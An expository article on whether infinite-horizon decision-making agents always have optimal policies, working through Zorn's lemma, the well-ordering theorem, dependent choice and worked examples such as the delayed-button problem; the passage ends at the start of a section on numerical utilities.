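# Do infinite-horizon AI agents always have optimal policies? Zorn's lemma, well-ordered preferences and maximal elements

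## The question, the terms and a first example

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. An optimal policy is at least as good as every other policy open to the agent. An agent has an infinite horizon if the interaction has no last step.

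*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the standard result that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that achieves the optimal values without randomising. These processes are models with finitely many states and actions, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A model that departs even slightly from these conditions may have no optimal policy.

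### The delayed button

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent with two actions, in effect pressing a button or waiting. The first press, at step t, gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Later presses give no reward, and an agent that never presses gets 0. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward counts the same at step 1,000 as at step 2.

| First press at step | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | never |
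|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

If a policy first presses at step t, waiting one more step raises the payoff by 1/t − 1/(t+1). This gain is always positive, though at step 100 it is only about 0.0001. Never pressing is worse than pressing at step 2. So for every policy there is a better one, and the agent has no optimal policy.

Randomising doesn't give the agent an optimal policy either. If it tosses a fair coin at each step and presses on the first heads, its expected payoff is about 0.31, less than it would get by pressing at step 2. In general, every outcome of a randomised policy has a payoff below 1, so the policy's expected payoff V is below 1. Pressing at any step later than 1/(1 − V) then gives a payoff greater than V.

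The agent can compare any two policies by their payoffs, and its preferences never form a cycle. No policy is optimal because the game has no last step. If the game ended after step 100, pressing at step 100 would be optimal. The textbook theorem doesn't apply here because the payoff depends on the step number, so each state would have to include that number, and there would be infinitely many states.

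*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an older, similar example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and it gets reward only on holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the lifetime, the longer the opening stretch of work, and in the limit the agent works for ever and gets no reward. But this agent could collect unlimited reward by alternating work and rest, so its problem is that a limit of good plans can be a terrible plan. The total of undiscounted rewards may not even settle to a definite value, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out. In the button problem, by contrast, every policy has a definite value between 0 and 1, and there is still no best one.

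Theorists who need an optimal policy sometimes assume that one exists. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove results about an AI system that maximises a flawed proxy for its designer's objective. They assume that the proxy ranks outcomes with a highest, a second-highest and so on, ties allowed. They also note that a maximising policy may not always exist, and assume that one does in their setting. The first assumption does not imply the second. Suppose there are only two outcomes, success and failure, and the nth policy succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n. Success is the highest-ranked outcome, but no policy is best because each is less likely to succeed than the next.

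Infinite-horizon agents do not always have optimal policies. To tell whether a particular agent has one, we need to check whether every chain of better and better policies has an available policy at least as good as all of them, as Zorn's lemma requires, and whether the agent can keep improving forever. We also need to check whether the value of a policy changes gradually or jumps as policies approach a limit, how the agent adds up its rewards, and how many states its environment can be in. If the agent's preference doesn't come from adding up rewards, we need to know what structure it has. We can also ask whether anyone can define or compute an optimal policy when one exists, and what the agent can reasonably do when none does.

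### How many policies there are

In the general setting of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent takes an action at each step and receives a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. A history lists the actions and percepts so far. A policy assigns to each history a probability distribution over actions, and it is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to a function from histories to actions, and *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the deterministic agents as the set of all such functions.

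That set grows quickly. With two actions, two possible percepts and three steps, the agent can face 1 history before its first action, 4 before its second and 16 before its third. A deterministic policy chooses one of the two actions for each of these 21 histories, so there are 2²¹ such policies, a little over two million. The number is finite for any fixed last step, as long as there are finitely many actions and percepts.

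With an infinite horizon and at least two actions, the deterministic policies are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows why. Suppose there were a complete list of policies, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each were run in the same deterministic environment. We could then build a new policy whose action at step 1 differs from policy 1's action at that step, whose action at step 2 differs from policy 2's, and so on down the list. The new policy differs from the nth policy at step n, for every n, so it is not on the list.

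The uncountable number of policies is not the reason the optimum is missing. In the button problem only the time of the first press matters, so the deterministic policies can be grouped by the step at which they first press, with one more group for those that never press. There are only countably many groups, yet none is best. An agent that gets the same payoff whatever it does also has uncountably many policies, and all of them are optimal.

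Every step in an infinite-horizon problem has a finite number, so there is no infinitely late step. An agent that plans to press "at the end" has no step at which to do it, so it never presses.

### Comparing policies

A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". The relation is a preorder if it is reflexive (every policy is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). Ranking policies by their numerical payoffs gives a preorder. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) uses the term "pullback preorder" for an order carried back along a function in this way. A preorder allows ties between different policies, which the button problem requires because pressing at step 1 and never pressing both have a payoff of 0. The agent is indifferent between them, which means that each is at least as good as the other.

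The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It strictly prefers pressing at step 2 to pressing at step 1.

A preference is complete if, for any two policies, at least one is at least as good as the other. Any preference based on a single numerical payoff is complete, but preferences in general need not be, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Having no ranking differs from indifference, in which the agent has compared the options and judged them equally good.

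A chain is a set of policies any two of which the agent can compare. The policies of pressing at steps 1, 2 and 3 form a chain, and so does the set of all button policies, because the button preference is complete. An upper bound of a set is an available policy at least as good as every member of the set. For example, pressing at step 10 is an upper bound for pressing at steps 1, 2 and 3. The set of all policies that press at some step has no upper bound, because no available policy is at least as good as all of them. Adding a second button that yields exactly 1 would make such a policy available.

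When policies have numerical values, the supremum is the least number that no policy's value exceeds. It can exist even if no policy attains it. In the button problem, for example, the supremum is 1, and the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes but can't reach it. If the game ended at step 100, the supremum would be 0.99, and pressing at step 100 would attain it.

### Maximal and best

A policy is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no available policy to it. It is best, or optimal, if it is at least as good as every available policy. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent's preferences are complete, but with incomplete preferences a policy can be maximal without being optimal.

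Suppose an agent spends a charity's budget year after year and has three policies: always fund schools, always fund clinics, or always leave the money in the bank. Schools teach two more people a year to read, and clinics help two more people a year reach the age of sixty. The agent counts one policy as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on both measures. Schools and clinics are then both better than the bank, but the agent can't compare them with each other. Both are maximal because no policy is better than either of them, but neither is best because a best policy must be at least as good as every other.

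A best policy is always maximal, and the converse holds if the preference is complete. Suppose M is maximal and P is any other policy. By completeness, M ≽ P or P ≽ M. If only P ≽ M held, the agent would strictly prefer P to M, and M would not be maximal. Therefore M ≽ P for every P, which makes M best.

An agent can have a best policy without complete preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone choosing among five objects prefers the first to each of the others but has never ranked the other four. Her preferences are incomplete, but the first object is still her best option. The entry also distinguishes gaps in preferences that more knowledge or reflection would close from gaps that nothing will close, such as a choice between destroying the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda to extinction. If the charity's agent has a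 gap of the first kind, it may yet find that schools or clinics are best, but if the gap is of the second kind, it can have at most a maximal policy.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study agents that learn from preferences instead of rewards. They call a policy optimal only if it is at least as good as every other policy from each history that can arise in the environment. This is stricter than comparing policies only from the first step, where a policy can count as best even if it would choose badly in situations it never reaches.

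### Why finite sets are safe

Any finite, non-empty set of policies with a transitive preference has a maximal member. We can find one by starting with any policy and repeatedly moving to a policy the agent strictly prefers to the current one, until there is none.

This walk can never return to a policy it has left. Strict preference is transitive because ≽ is, so each policy on the walk is strictly better than all the earlier ones. A return would make some policy strictly better than itself, which is impossible by definition. With n policies, the walk makes at most n − 1 moves, and the policy where it stops is maximal. If the preference is also complete, that policy is best.

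Transitivity does real work here. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A has only three options and no maximal one, because the walk just goes round. (Ruling out such cycles would be enough by itself. Full transitivity is more than the argument needs.)

The argument covers the two million deterministic policies of the three-step agent, but not every agent with a last step. If the agent may randomise, even a single choice between two actions gives infinitely many policies, one for each probability p of pressing. Suppose an agent prefers higher values of p, except that it ranks p = 1 below everything else. This preference is complete and transitive, but the agent has no best policy, because for every p below 1 there is a higher p, also below 1, that it prefers. Colaço Carr and colleagues work with a finite horizon throughout, and they still need conditions on the preference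 to guarantee an optimum.

Most of the proof still works for an infinite set. The walk never returns to a policy it has left, and if it stops, it stops at a maximal policy. But the counting step fails, because with infinitely many policies the walk may never run out of new ones. In the button problem, it goes from step 1 to step 2 to step 3 and so on without stopping. It can't jump to the top of that sequence either, because no available policy is at least as good as every policy in it. Zorn's lemma requires every chain to have such an upper bound.

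## What Zorn's lemma and the well-ordering theorem guarantee

Zorn's lemma applies to partial orders, which are preorders without ties, so if x and y are each at least as good as the other, they are the same element. The lemma guarantees that a non-empty partially ordered set has a maximal element if every chain in it has an upper bound in the set. That set can consist of an agent's policies if we leave ties aside for now. The lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice and to the well-ordering theorem.

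### Three equivalent principles

The axiom of choice guarantees that every family of non-empty sets has a choice function, which picks one member from each set. For finite families, this follows from the other axioms of set theory. Blass and Kulshreshtha (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice*, explain the infinite case with an example from Bertrand Russell. A billionaire owns infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. His butler can select one shoe from each pair by always taking the left one. But the two socks in a pair are indistinguishable, so he has no such rule for them, and only the axiom guarantees that a selection exists.

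In the button problem, as with the shoes, every press time has a better one, and the rule "one step later" picks it out. Other agents may have a better alternative to every policy but, like the butler with the socks, no rule for picking one. The axiom of choice still guarantees that a function picking a better alternative to each policy exists, but it gives no way to construct that function.

By the well-ordering theorem, every set has a well-order, which is a total order (a partial order that compares any two members) in which every non-empty subset has a least element. The usual order of the natural numbers is a well-order. There is no least integer, so the usual order of the integers is not a well-order, but listing them as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on gives one. The non-negative real numbers have a least element, 0, but the positive real numbers do not, and Blass and Kulshreshtha warn that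 proving that a well-order exists takes more work in that case.

Given the other standard axioms, the axiom of choice, Zorn's lemma and the well-ordering theorem each imply the other two. We can get a choice function from the well-ordering theorem by well-ordering all the members of all the sets and picking the least member of each set. We can also get one from Zorn's lemma by considering partial choice functions, which pick from only some of the sets, and ranking one function above another if the first extends the second. Functions in a chain never pick different members from the same set, so we can combine them into a single function that is an upper bound for the chain. Zorn's lemma then gives a maximal partial choice function, which must pick from every set because otherwise we could extend it by one more pick.

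Mathematicians have recorded more than 200 statements equivalent to the axiom of choice, according to John Bell's book *The Axiom of Choice*. These equivalences are not intuitive. Jerry Bona joked in 1977 that the axiom is obviously true, the well-ordering principle is obviously false, and nobody can tell about Zorn's lemma.

Georg Cantor proposed the well-ordering principle in 1883 without a proof. Ernst Zermelo formulated the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove the principle, and critics objected that the axiom does not specify how to make the choices. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that adding the axiom to the rest of set theory cannot create a contradiction, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the other axioms do not imply it.

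Principles similar to Zorn's lemma were in use before Zorn proposed his. According to the chronology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, Felix Hausdorff stated the first explicit one in 1909 and several more in 1914, and Kazimierz Kuratowski used others in 1922. Max Zorn, apparently unaware of this work, proposed his principle in *A Remark on Method in Transfinite Algebra* in 1935, as an axiom that would make proofs in algebra shorter than the well-ordering theorem did. His version covers only collections of sets ordered by inclusion, where the union of any chain is in the collection. The general version first appeared in the work of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, according to Diagonal Argument's *Set Theory Jottings 6. Zorn’s Lemma* (2025).

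### The climb to a maximal policy

The informal argument for the lemma extends the walk that finds a maximal policy in a finite set. If infinitely many moves don't reach a maximal policy, the policies visited still form a chain. By hypothesis that chain has an upper bound, so we move to that bound and continue.

Suppose an agent has three buttons and only its first press pays. At step t, button A pays 1 − 1/t and button B pays 2 − 1/t, while button C pays 2 at any step. The climb through better and better policies starts with the policy of pressing A at step 1, then moves to the policy of waiting and pressing A at step 2, and so on. Every policy in this sequence pays less than 1, and pressing B at step 1 pays 1, so it is an upper bound for the sequence. The climb continues through later presses of B, and after this second infinite sequence it reaches C, which no policy beats. If we remove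 button C, no policy is an upper bound for the presses of B, so the climb cannot continue past them.

The axiom of choice lets us pick a better policy at each ordinary move and an upper bound at each jump, where the lemma's hypothesis guarantees that one exists. The first infinite run needs only the principle of dependent choices, a much weaker axiom for sequences in which each pick depends on the one before. The climb must end because it never returns to a policy it has left. If it went on through every possible stage, it would visit more policies than any set can contain.

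A rigorous proof must handle a climb that may pass through many infinite runs. Incatasciato and Sánchez Terraf (2024), in *Chain Bounding, the leanest proof of Zorn's lemma*, do this without transfinite numbers. They first prove, without the axiom of choice, that no function can assign to every chain a strict upper bound, meaning an element strictly above everything in the chain.

Suppose there were such a function f. Call a chain "good" if, after any opening stretch S that is not the whole chain, the next element is f(S). Given any two good chains, one is an opening stretch of the other. To see this, take the longest opening stretch they share. If both chains went on beyond it, the next element of each would be f of that stretch, so they would share a longer one. It follows that the union U of all good chains is itself a good chain. But adding f(U) on top of U gives a good chain that U does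 not contain, which contradicts the definition of U.

Zorn's lemma now follows. Suppose every chain has an upper bound but nothing is maximal. Take any chain and an upper bound u of it. Since u is not maximal, something is strictly better than u, and by transitivity it is strictly better than everything in the chain. The axiom of choice picks one such strict upper bound for each chain, which gives the function f that cannot exist. So something is maximal. Incatasciato and Sánchez Terraf also checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, in 420 lines of code.

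Good chains are always well-ordered, so the lemma needs upper bounds only for well-ordered chains. We can also apply the lemma to just the policies that are at least as good as a given policy P. Under the lemma's hypothesis, every policy that is not maximal is therefore worse than some maximal policy.

### Policies that tie

Policies that differ only after histories that never occur produce the same results, so the agent ranks them equally. Its preference is therefore usually a preorder rather than a partial order, so Zorn's lemma doesn't apply to it directly.

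The solution is to put policies in the same group when the agent is indifferent between them, and to rank group [A] at or above group [B] when A ≽ B. The ranking doesn't depend on which members we compare. If A ≽ B, A′ ties with A, and B′ ties with B, then A′ ≽ A ≽ B ≽ B′, so A′ ≽ B′ by transitivity. Two different groups can't tie, because their members would then belong to the same group. The groups are therefore partially ordered.

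If every chain of policies has an upper bound, so does every chain of groups. Any two policies from the groups in a chain are comparable, so together these policies form a chain with some upper bound U, and [U] is an upper bound for the groups. Zorn's lemma then gives a maximal group, and every policy in it is maximal. In the button problem with an added button that always pays exactly 1, the maximal group contains every policy that presses the new button before any other, at whatever step. Some references skip the grouping. For example, nLab's *Zorn's lemma* states its definitions for preorders from the start.

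### Complete preferences make the lemma circular

If an agent's preference is complete, the agent can compare any two policies, so the set of all its available policies is a chain. Zorn's lemma requires every chain to have an upper bound. An upper bound for this chain is an available policy at least as good as every available policy, which is the definition of a best policy. Verifying the lemma's hypothesis therefore already proves that a best policy exists.

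The converse also holds, because a best policy is an upper bound for every chain. So for a complete preference, every chain has an upper bound exactly when there is a best policy. This equivalence follows from the definitions and doesn't need the axiom of choice.

This covers every agent that ranks its policies by a single number, such as expected total reward. For such an agent, the usual form of Zorn's lemma can show that an optimal policy exists only if we already know that one does, so a proof has to use properties of those numbers. Wyeth and Hutter, for example, rely on the continuity of the agent's utility function and the compactness of the space of histories. The version of the lemma that requires upper bounds only for well-ordered chains is less circular, since the preference need not well-order the whole set of policies. For numerical values, it is enough to check that every ascending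 sequence of policies has an upper bound.

Zorn's lemma is useful when preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent can make infinitely many promises, some pairs of which conflict. It can keep any collection of promises that contains no conflicting pair. It considers one policy at least as good as another if the first keeps every promise the second keeps.

Take any non-empty chain of these policies and combine all the promises that they keep. For any two promises in this collection, one policy in the chain keeps the first and one keeps the second. One of these policies keeps everything the other keeps, so it keeps both promises, and they can't conflict. The collection therefore has no conflicts, and a policy that keeps all of it is an upper bound for the chain. By Zorn's lemma, there is a policy to which the agent can't add another promise without a conflict.

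There may still be no best policy. If promises 1 and 2 conflict and no others do, the agent can keep everything except promise 1 or everything except promise 2. Both policies are maximal, and it can't compare them. Here the hypothesis of the lemma holds even though the set of all policies has no upper bound. (If the promises come in a numbered list, the agent doesn't need the lemma. It can go down the list and accept every promise that doesn't conflict with one it has already accepted. The lemma also covers collections too large to list.)

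The hypothesis that every chain has an upper bound is sufficient for a maximal policy but not necessary. Suppose the agent in the button problem can also leave the game for something it can't compare with any payoff. Leaving is then maximal because nothing is better than it, even though the chain of press times still has no upper bound. A chain without an upper bound rules out a best policy, but it rules out a maximal one only if the preference is complete.

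### Two mistakes about well-ordering

Every set can be well-ordered, including an agent's set of policies, but concluding from this that one policy must be optimal involves two mistakes.

The first is to assume that the well-order matches the agent's preference. Zermelo's theorem guarantees that some well-order exists, and the proof shows how arbitrary it can be. A choice function picks one policy from the set of all policies, then one from those that remain, and so on, past infinitely many picks if necessary, until none are left. The well-order is the order of the picks, and the agent's preference plays no part in it.

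In the button problem, we can order the options by listing the press times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and placing "never press" after all of them. This is a well-order because every non-empty subset has a least element. Its greatest element is "never press", which pays 0 and ties for the worst option. We could put any other option last by well-ordering the rest and adding it at the end, so coming last in some well-order doesn't show that a policy is best.

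The second mistake is to expect a greatest element from a well-order, which guarantees only least elements. If we leave out "never press" and rank the press times by payoff, from lowest to highest, we get 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is a well-order, and it matches the agent's preference exactly. Its least element, pressing at step 1, is the worst option, and it has no greatest element. So even if an agent's own preference well-orders its policies, this guarantees only that there is a worst policy.

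A best policy is guaranteed to exist if the reverse of the preference order is a well-order, because every non-empty set of policies then has a greatest element. For example, suppose pressing a button at step t gives a reward of 1/t. Pressing at step 1 is best, and if the button is locked until step 10, pressing at step 10 is best. This condition is stronger than necessary. If an agent's policies take every value from 0 to 1, including 1, it has a best policy, even though there is no best policy among those with values below 1.

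We therefore can't use the well-ordering theorem to determine whether an agent has an optimal policy. The theorem holds both for the agent with the delayed button, which has no optimal policy, and for an agent with only one policy, which is automatically optimal.

### Filling the gaps in a preference

If an agent's preference is incomplete, we might fill in the missing comparisons and then look for a best policy. The missing comparisons can always be filled in consistently. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order extends to a total order, which keeps the existing rankings and adds the missing ones. Kenneth Arrow stated, and Bengt Hansson later proved, that every preorder extends to a complete preorder in which all the original strict preferences remain strict.

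The standard proof applies Zorn's lemma to orders instead of policies. We consider all the partial orders that extend the given one, and place one above another if it keeps all of the other's rankings. For any chain of these orders, combining all their rankings gives another partial order, which is an upper bound. The lemma therefore gives a maximal order. If that order left x and y unranked, we could rank x and everything above it over y and everything below it. This would create no cycles and give a larger order, which contradicts maximality. The maximal order is therefore total.

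Other proofs use weaker assumptions. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) derives the theorem from the compactness theorem of logic, which reduces the infinite case to finite sets of options. nLab's *linear extension of a partial order* notes that the ultrafilter principle, which is weaker than the full axiom of choice, is enough to prove the theorem.

Szpilrajn's theorem leaves open how to fill each gap. By a corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), if a transitive relation does not rank b at or above a, then it has a complete and transitive extension that ranks a strictly above b. An agent that can't compare a and b could therefore complete its preference with either one strictly above the other, as the charity's agent could with schools and clinics. *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part* (2011) also gives Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller's theorem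 that a partial order is the intersection of all its total extensions. All the extensions therefore agree only on the rankings that the agent started with.

Completing a preference can also leave an agent with no maximal policy when it previously had many. Suppose an agent must choose one cause to fund forever from an infinite list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it can't compare any two of them. Every policy is maximal, since none is better than any other. The hypothesis of Zorn's lemma holds because no chain contains more than one policy. We can complete the preference by ranking each cause above the one before it. The new preference is transitive and consistent with the old one, but it has no best policy. It has the same structure as the delayed button. If we reverse the ranking instead, cause 1 is best.

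In general, a preference has some completion with a best policy exactly when it has a maximal policy. If M is best in a completion, the agent can't have strictly preferred any policy to M originally, because the completion would have kept that strict preference. So M was maximal. Conversely, if M is maximal, we can rank M, along with any policies that tie with it, at or above every other policy. This doesn't reverse any strict preference, because the agent strictly preferred nothing to M. By Arrow and Hansson's version of the theorem, we can then fill the remaining gaps to get a completion in which M is best.

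If an agent has finitely many policies, every completion of its preference has a best policy. A completion may have none if there are infinitely many policies, so anyone who completes the preference to obtain a best policy has to choose a completion that has one.

### Why the preference must be transitive

If preferences have no cycles, a finite set of options must have a maximal one, but an infinite set might have none, even if every chain has an upper bound.

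Suppose an agent can press a button at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. It considers each step at least as good as itself and strictly better than the step before, but it can't compare steps that are further apart. This preference has no cycles, but it is not transitive, because step 3 is better than step 2 and step 2 is better than step 1, yet the agent can't compare step 3 with step 1.

The only non-empty chains are single numbers and neighbouring pairs. Each pair {n, n + 1} has the upper bound n + 1, and each single number is its own upper bound. Every chain therefore has an upper bound, but no number is maximal, because n + 1 is better than n. The proof of Zorn's lemma fails at the step that uses transitivity. For example, 2 is an upper bound of {1, 2} and 3 is strictly better than 2, but 3 is not an upper bound of that chain because the agent can't compare it with 1.

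This example conflicts with a claim in *Extension of Zorn's Lemma to Arbitrary Binary Relations*, a preprint by Andrikopoulos (2023). Andrikopoulos aims to extend the lemma to relations that are not transitive, which are common in the theory of voting and social choice. Such relations often have no maximal element, so the preprint replaces maximal elements with "top cycles". A cycle is either a single option or a set in which a series of preferences leads from any member to any other. It is a top cycle if no option outside it is at least as good as any option inside it. The preprint's main theorem is that if every chain has an upper bound, there is a top cycle.

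Its corollary is that the Schwartz set is non-empty whenever every chain has an upper bound. Thomas Schwartz introduced this set as a substitute for the set of maximal options. Call a set undominated if no option outside it is at least as good as any option inside it. The Schwartz set is the union of the minimal undominated sets, those that contain no smaller undominated set.

In the number example, every chain has an upper bound, but the Schwartz set is empty. If an undominated set contains n, it must also contain n + 1, which is better than n, and therefore every later number. So every non-empty undominated set has the form {m, m + 1, m + 2, …}. Removing m leaves a smaller non-empty undominated set, so none is minimal.

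A second definition of the Schwartz set gives the same result. In *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026), an option x belongs to the set if, whenever a path of preferences leads from some y down to x, another leads from x down to y. For every number n, a path leads from n + 1 down to n but none leads back, so no number belongs to the set.

The main theorem fails on the same example. No series of preferences leads back from a smaller number to a larger one, so the only cycles are single numbers. None of these is a top cycle, because n + 1 is better than n.

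The error is in an early step of the proof, where Andrikopoulos takes a chain D that has no upper bound outside itself and concludes that D is undominated. The chain {1, 2} is a counterexample. It has no upper bound outside itself, since no number except 1 and 2 is at least as good as 1. But 3 is better than 2, so the chain is not undominated.

A weaker result holds for arbitrary relations. We first make the relation transitive by adding every comparison that follows from a series of existing ones. If every chain in the enlarged relation has an upper bound, Zorn's lemma for preorders gives a maximal group of tied options, which is a top cycle of the original relation. For the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three stamps tie in the enlarged relation and form the top cycle. In the number example, the enlarged relation ranks each number above all smaller ones, so the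 numbers form a single chain with no upper bound and the lemma does not apply.

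## Checking for endless improvement

To apply Zorn's lemma, we need an upper bound for every chain of policies, and an agent can have a great many chains. It is often easier to look for an ascending sequence, an infinite list of policies in which the agent strictly prefers each one to the one before. In the delayed button problem, the policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2", and so on form such a sequence. An agent that keeps waiting for the next, better step never presses, as in the procrastination paradox.

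A preference with no infinite ascending sequence is upward well-founded. Suppose pressing at step t gives a reward of 1/t instead, and never pressing still gives 0. An agent that starts with "never press" could switch to pressing at step 1,000, then at step 999, and so on down to step 1, making 1,000 improvements. If it had first switched to pressing at step 1,000,000, it could have made a million. Every series of improvements ends, but a series can be arbitrarily long.

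### Maximal members in every set

A preference has no ascending sequence exactly when every non-empty set of policies has a maximal member.

Suppose first that every non-empty set of policies has a maximal member. Then there can be no ascending sequence, because its policies would form a non-empty set in which each policy is worse than the next, so none would be maximal. This half of the proof needs no form of the axiom of choice.

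For the other half, suppose that some non-empty set S of policies has no maximal member. We can start with any policy in S. Since it isn't maximal, S contains a better one, and we pick that next. No policy in S is maximal, so we can repeat this step forever and get an infinite ascending sequence.

This half uses the principle of dependent choices. Let X be a non-empty set and R a relation on X such that every x in X has some y in X with x R y. The principle guarantees an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … in X with x₁ R x₂, x₂ R x₃ and so on. In our proof, X is the set S, and x R y means that the agent strictly prefers y to x.

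This needs an axiom because ordinary induction only shows that there are improving sequences of every finite length. These sequences may have nothing in common, and induction doesn't join them into a single infinite one. We don't need the axiom if a rule determines each pick, as in the button problem. For example, if the policies come in a numbered list, we can always pick the lowest-numbered improvement.

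Diener (1994), in *A Remark on Ascending Chain Conditions, the Countable Axiom of Choice*, credits Oswald Teichmüller with first formulating dependent choice, and Paul Bernays and Alfred Tarski with finding it independently later. Dependent choice follows from the axiom of choice but does not imply it. According to Turinici (2015), in *Ultrametric fixed points in reduced axiomatic systems*, dependent choice seems to be enough for a large part of ordinary mathematics.

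Any proof of our theorem needs dependent choice, because the theorem implies it. Wolk (1983), in *On the Principle of Dependent Choices and Some Forms of Zorn's Lemma*, proved that dependent choice is equivalent to a weak form of Zorn's lemma: if every chain in a non-empty partially ordered set is finite, the set has a maximal element. To derive dependent choice from this lemma, we take a relation R as above and consider the finite sequences in which each term is related to the next, ranking one sequence above another if it extends it. Every sequence has an extension, so none is maximal, and by the lemma some chain of sequences must be infinite. Joining the sequences in that chain gives the infinite sequence that dependent choice requires. A set whose chains are all finite has no infinite ascending sequence, so our theorem includes Wolk's weak lemma as a special case. *The Ordering Principle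 and Dependent Choice* (2025) uses a similar equivalence: dependent choice holds exactly when every tree without maximal nodes contains an infinite increasing chain.

### Preferences that are not transitive

Neither half of the proof used transitivity, so looking for ascending sequences works even where Zorn's lemma does not apply. For the agent that can compare only neighbouring press times, every chain has an upper bound, but the ascending sequence 1, 2, 3, … shows that no policy is maximal.

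If a preference has cycles, like the stamp collector's, an ascending sequence can repeat itself. According to a lemma in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022), every non-empty finite set of options has a maximal member exactly when the preference has no cycles.

Diener notes that making a strict preference transitive, by adding the comparisons that follow from existing ones, never changes whether every non-empty set has a maximal member, and that the proof needs no axiom of choice. Proving that this never creates an ascending sequence where there was none does require a form of choice. A finite series of old comparisons links each term of the new sequence to the next, and to recover an old ascending sequence we have to pick one such series for every pair of neighbours. Diener proved that the claim that an old sequence can always be recovered is equivalent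 to the axiom of choice for countable families of sets. Dependent choice implies that axiom, so anyone who accepts dependent choice can add the missing comparisons safely.

### What follows from what

For an agent with at least one policy and a transitive preference, each of these conditions implies the next:

1. There is no ascending sequence.
2. Every chain of policies has an upper bound.
3. There is a maximal policy.

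If there is no ascending sequence, every non-empty chain has a maximal member. The agent can compare any two policies in a chain, so this member is at least as good as all the others and is therefore an upper bound. (Any policy is an upper bound for the empty chain.) Since every chain has an upper bound, there is a maximal policy by Zorn's lemma. We can also skip the upper bounds and apply the theorem directly to the set of all policies, which needs only dependent choice instead of the full axiom of choice.

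Neither implication works in reverse, as two variants of the delayed button show. If the agent can also take exactly 1, the press times still form an ascending sequence, but taking 1 is an upper bound for every chain and is the best policy. If the agent can't take 1 but can leave for an outcome incomparable to pressing the button at any time, leaving is maximal, but the chain of press times has no upper bound.

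| Available policies | Ascending sequence? | Every chain has an upper bound? | Maximal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at step t for 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| Press at step t for 1 − 1/t, or take exactly 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Press at step t for 1 − 1/t, or leave for something incomparable | yes | no | yes |
| Press at step t for 1 − 1/t | yes | no | no |

The third row can occur only if the preference is incomplete.

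### Chains longer than any sequence

An ascending sequence of policies has an upper bound if some available policy is at least as good as every policy in the sequence. An agent can lack a maximal policy even when every ascending sequence has an upper bound, because some chains are so long that every sequence in them stays below some policy in the chain.

The standard example uses ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, and counting continues with ω + 1, ω + 2, and so on, then ω + ω and beyond. An ordinal is countable if only countably many ordinals come before it. There are uncountably many countable ordinals, and the first ordinal after all of them is ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal.

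Suppose an agent has one policy for each countable ordinal and prefers later ones. Every ascending sequence of these policies has an upper bound. Each ordinal in the sequence has only countably many ordinals before it, so the ordinals in the sequence and all those before them form a countable set. Since there are uncountably many countable ordinals, one of them comes after the whole set, and its policy is an upper bound for the sequence. Yet the agent has no best policy, because the policy for α + 1 is better than the policy for α for every countable ordinal α. Checking sequences can't reveal that the chain of all the policies has no upper bound.

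In principle, an ordinary agent with two actions could have a preference like this. The agent has uncountably many deterministic policies, and by the well-ordering theorem they can be well-ordered. The policies with countably many predecessors in that order form a chain of length ω₁. The agent could prefer later members of this chain to earlier ones and rank all its other policies equally at the bottom. But the theorem gives no way to construct the order, so this is a gap in a proof method more than a practical danger.

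Wolk's paper also shows how long the chains we check must be. Azriel Levy had extended dependent choice to longer sequences, in which each pick may depend on all the earlier ones. For each infinite cardinal length λ, Wolk proved that Levy's principle is equivalent to a version of Zorn's lemma, which says that a partial order has a maximal element if every well-ordered chain in it is shorter than λ and has an upper bound. When λ is the length of an ordinary infinite sequence, this version says that a nonempty partial order without infinite ascending sequences has a maximal element. Together, the versions for all λ are equivalent to the full axiom of choice.

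When λ is ω₁, every well-ordered chain is countable, so checking ascending sequences is enough. Suppose we list the members of a countable chain with no last member, in any order, and go down the list keeping each policy that is better than all those kept so far. The kept policies form an ascending sequence that eventually passes every member of the chain, so an upper bound for the sequence is also an upper bound for the chain.

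### Numerical utilities

We can prove directly that checking sequences is also enough when a real-valued utility represents the agent's preference, meaning that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its utility is at least as high.

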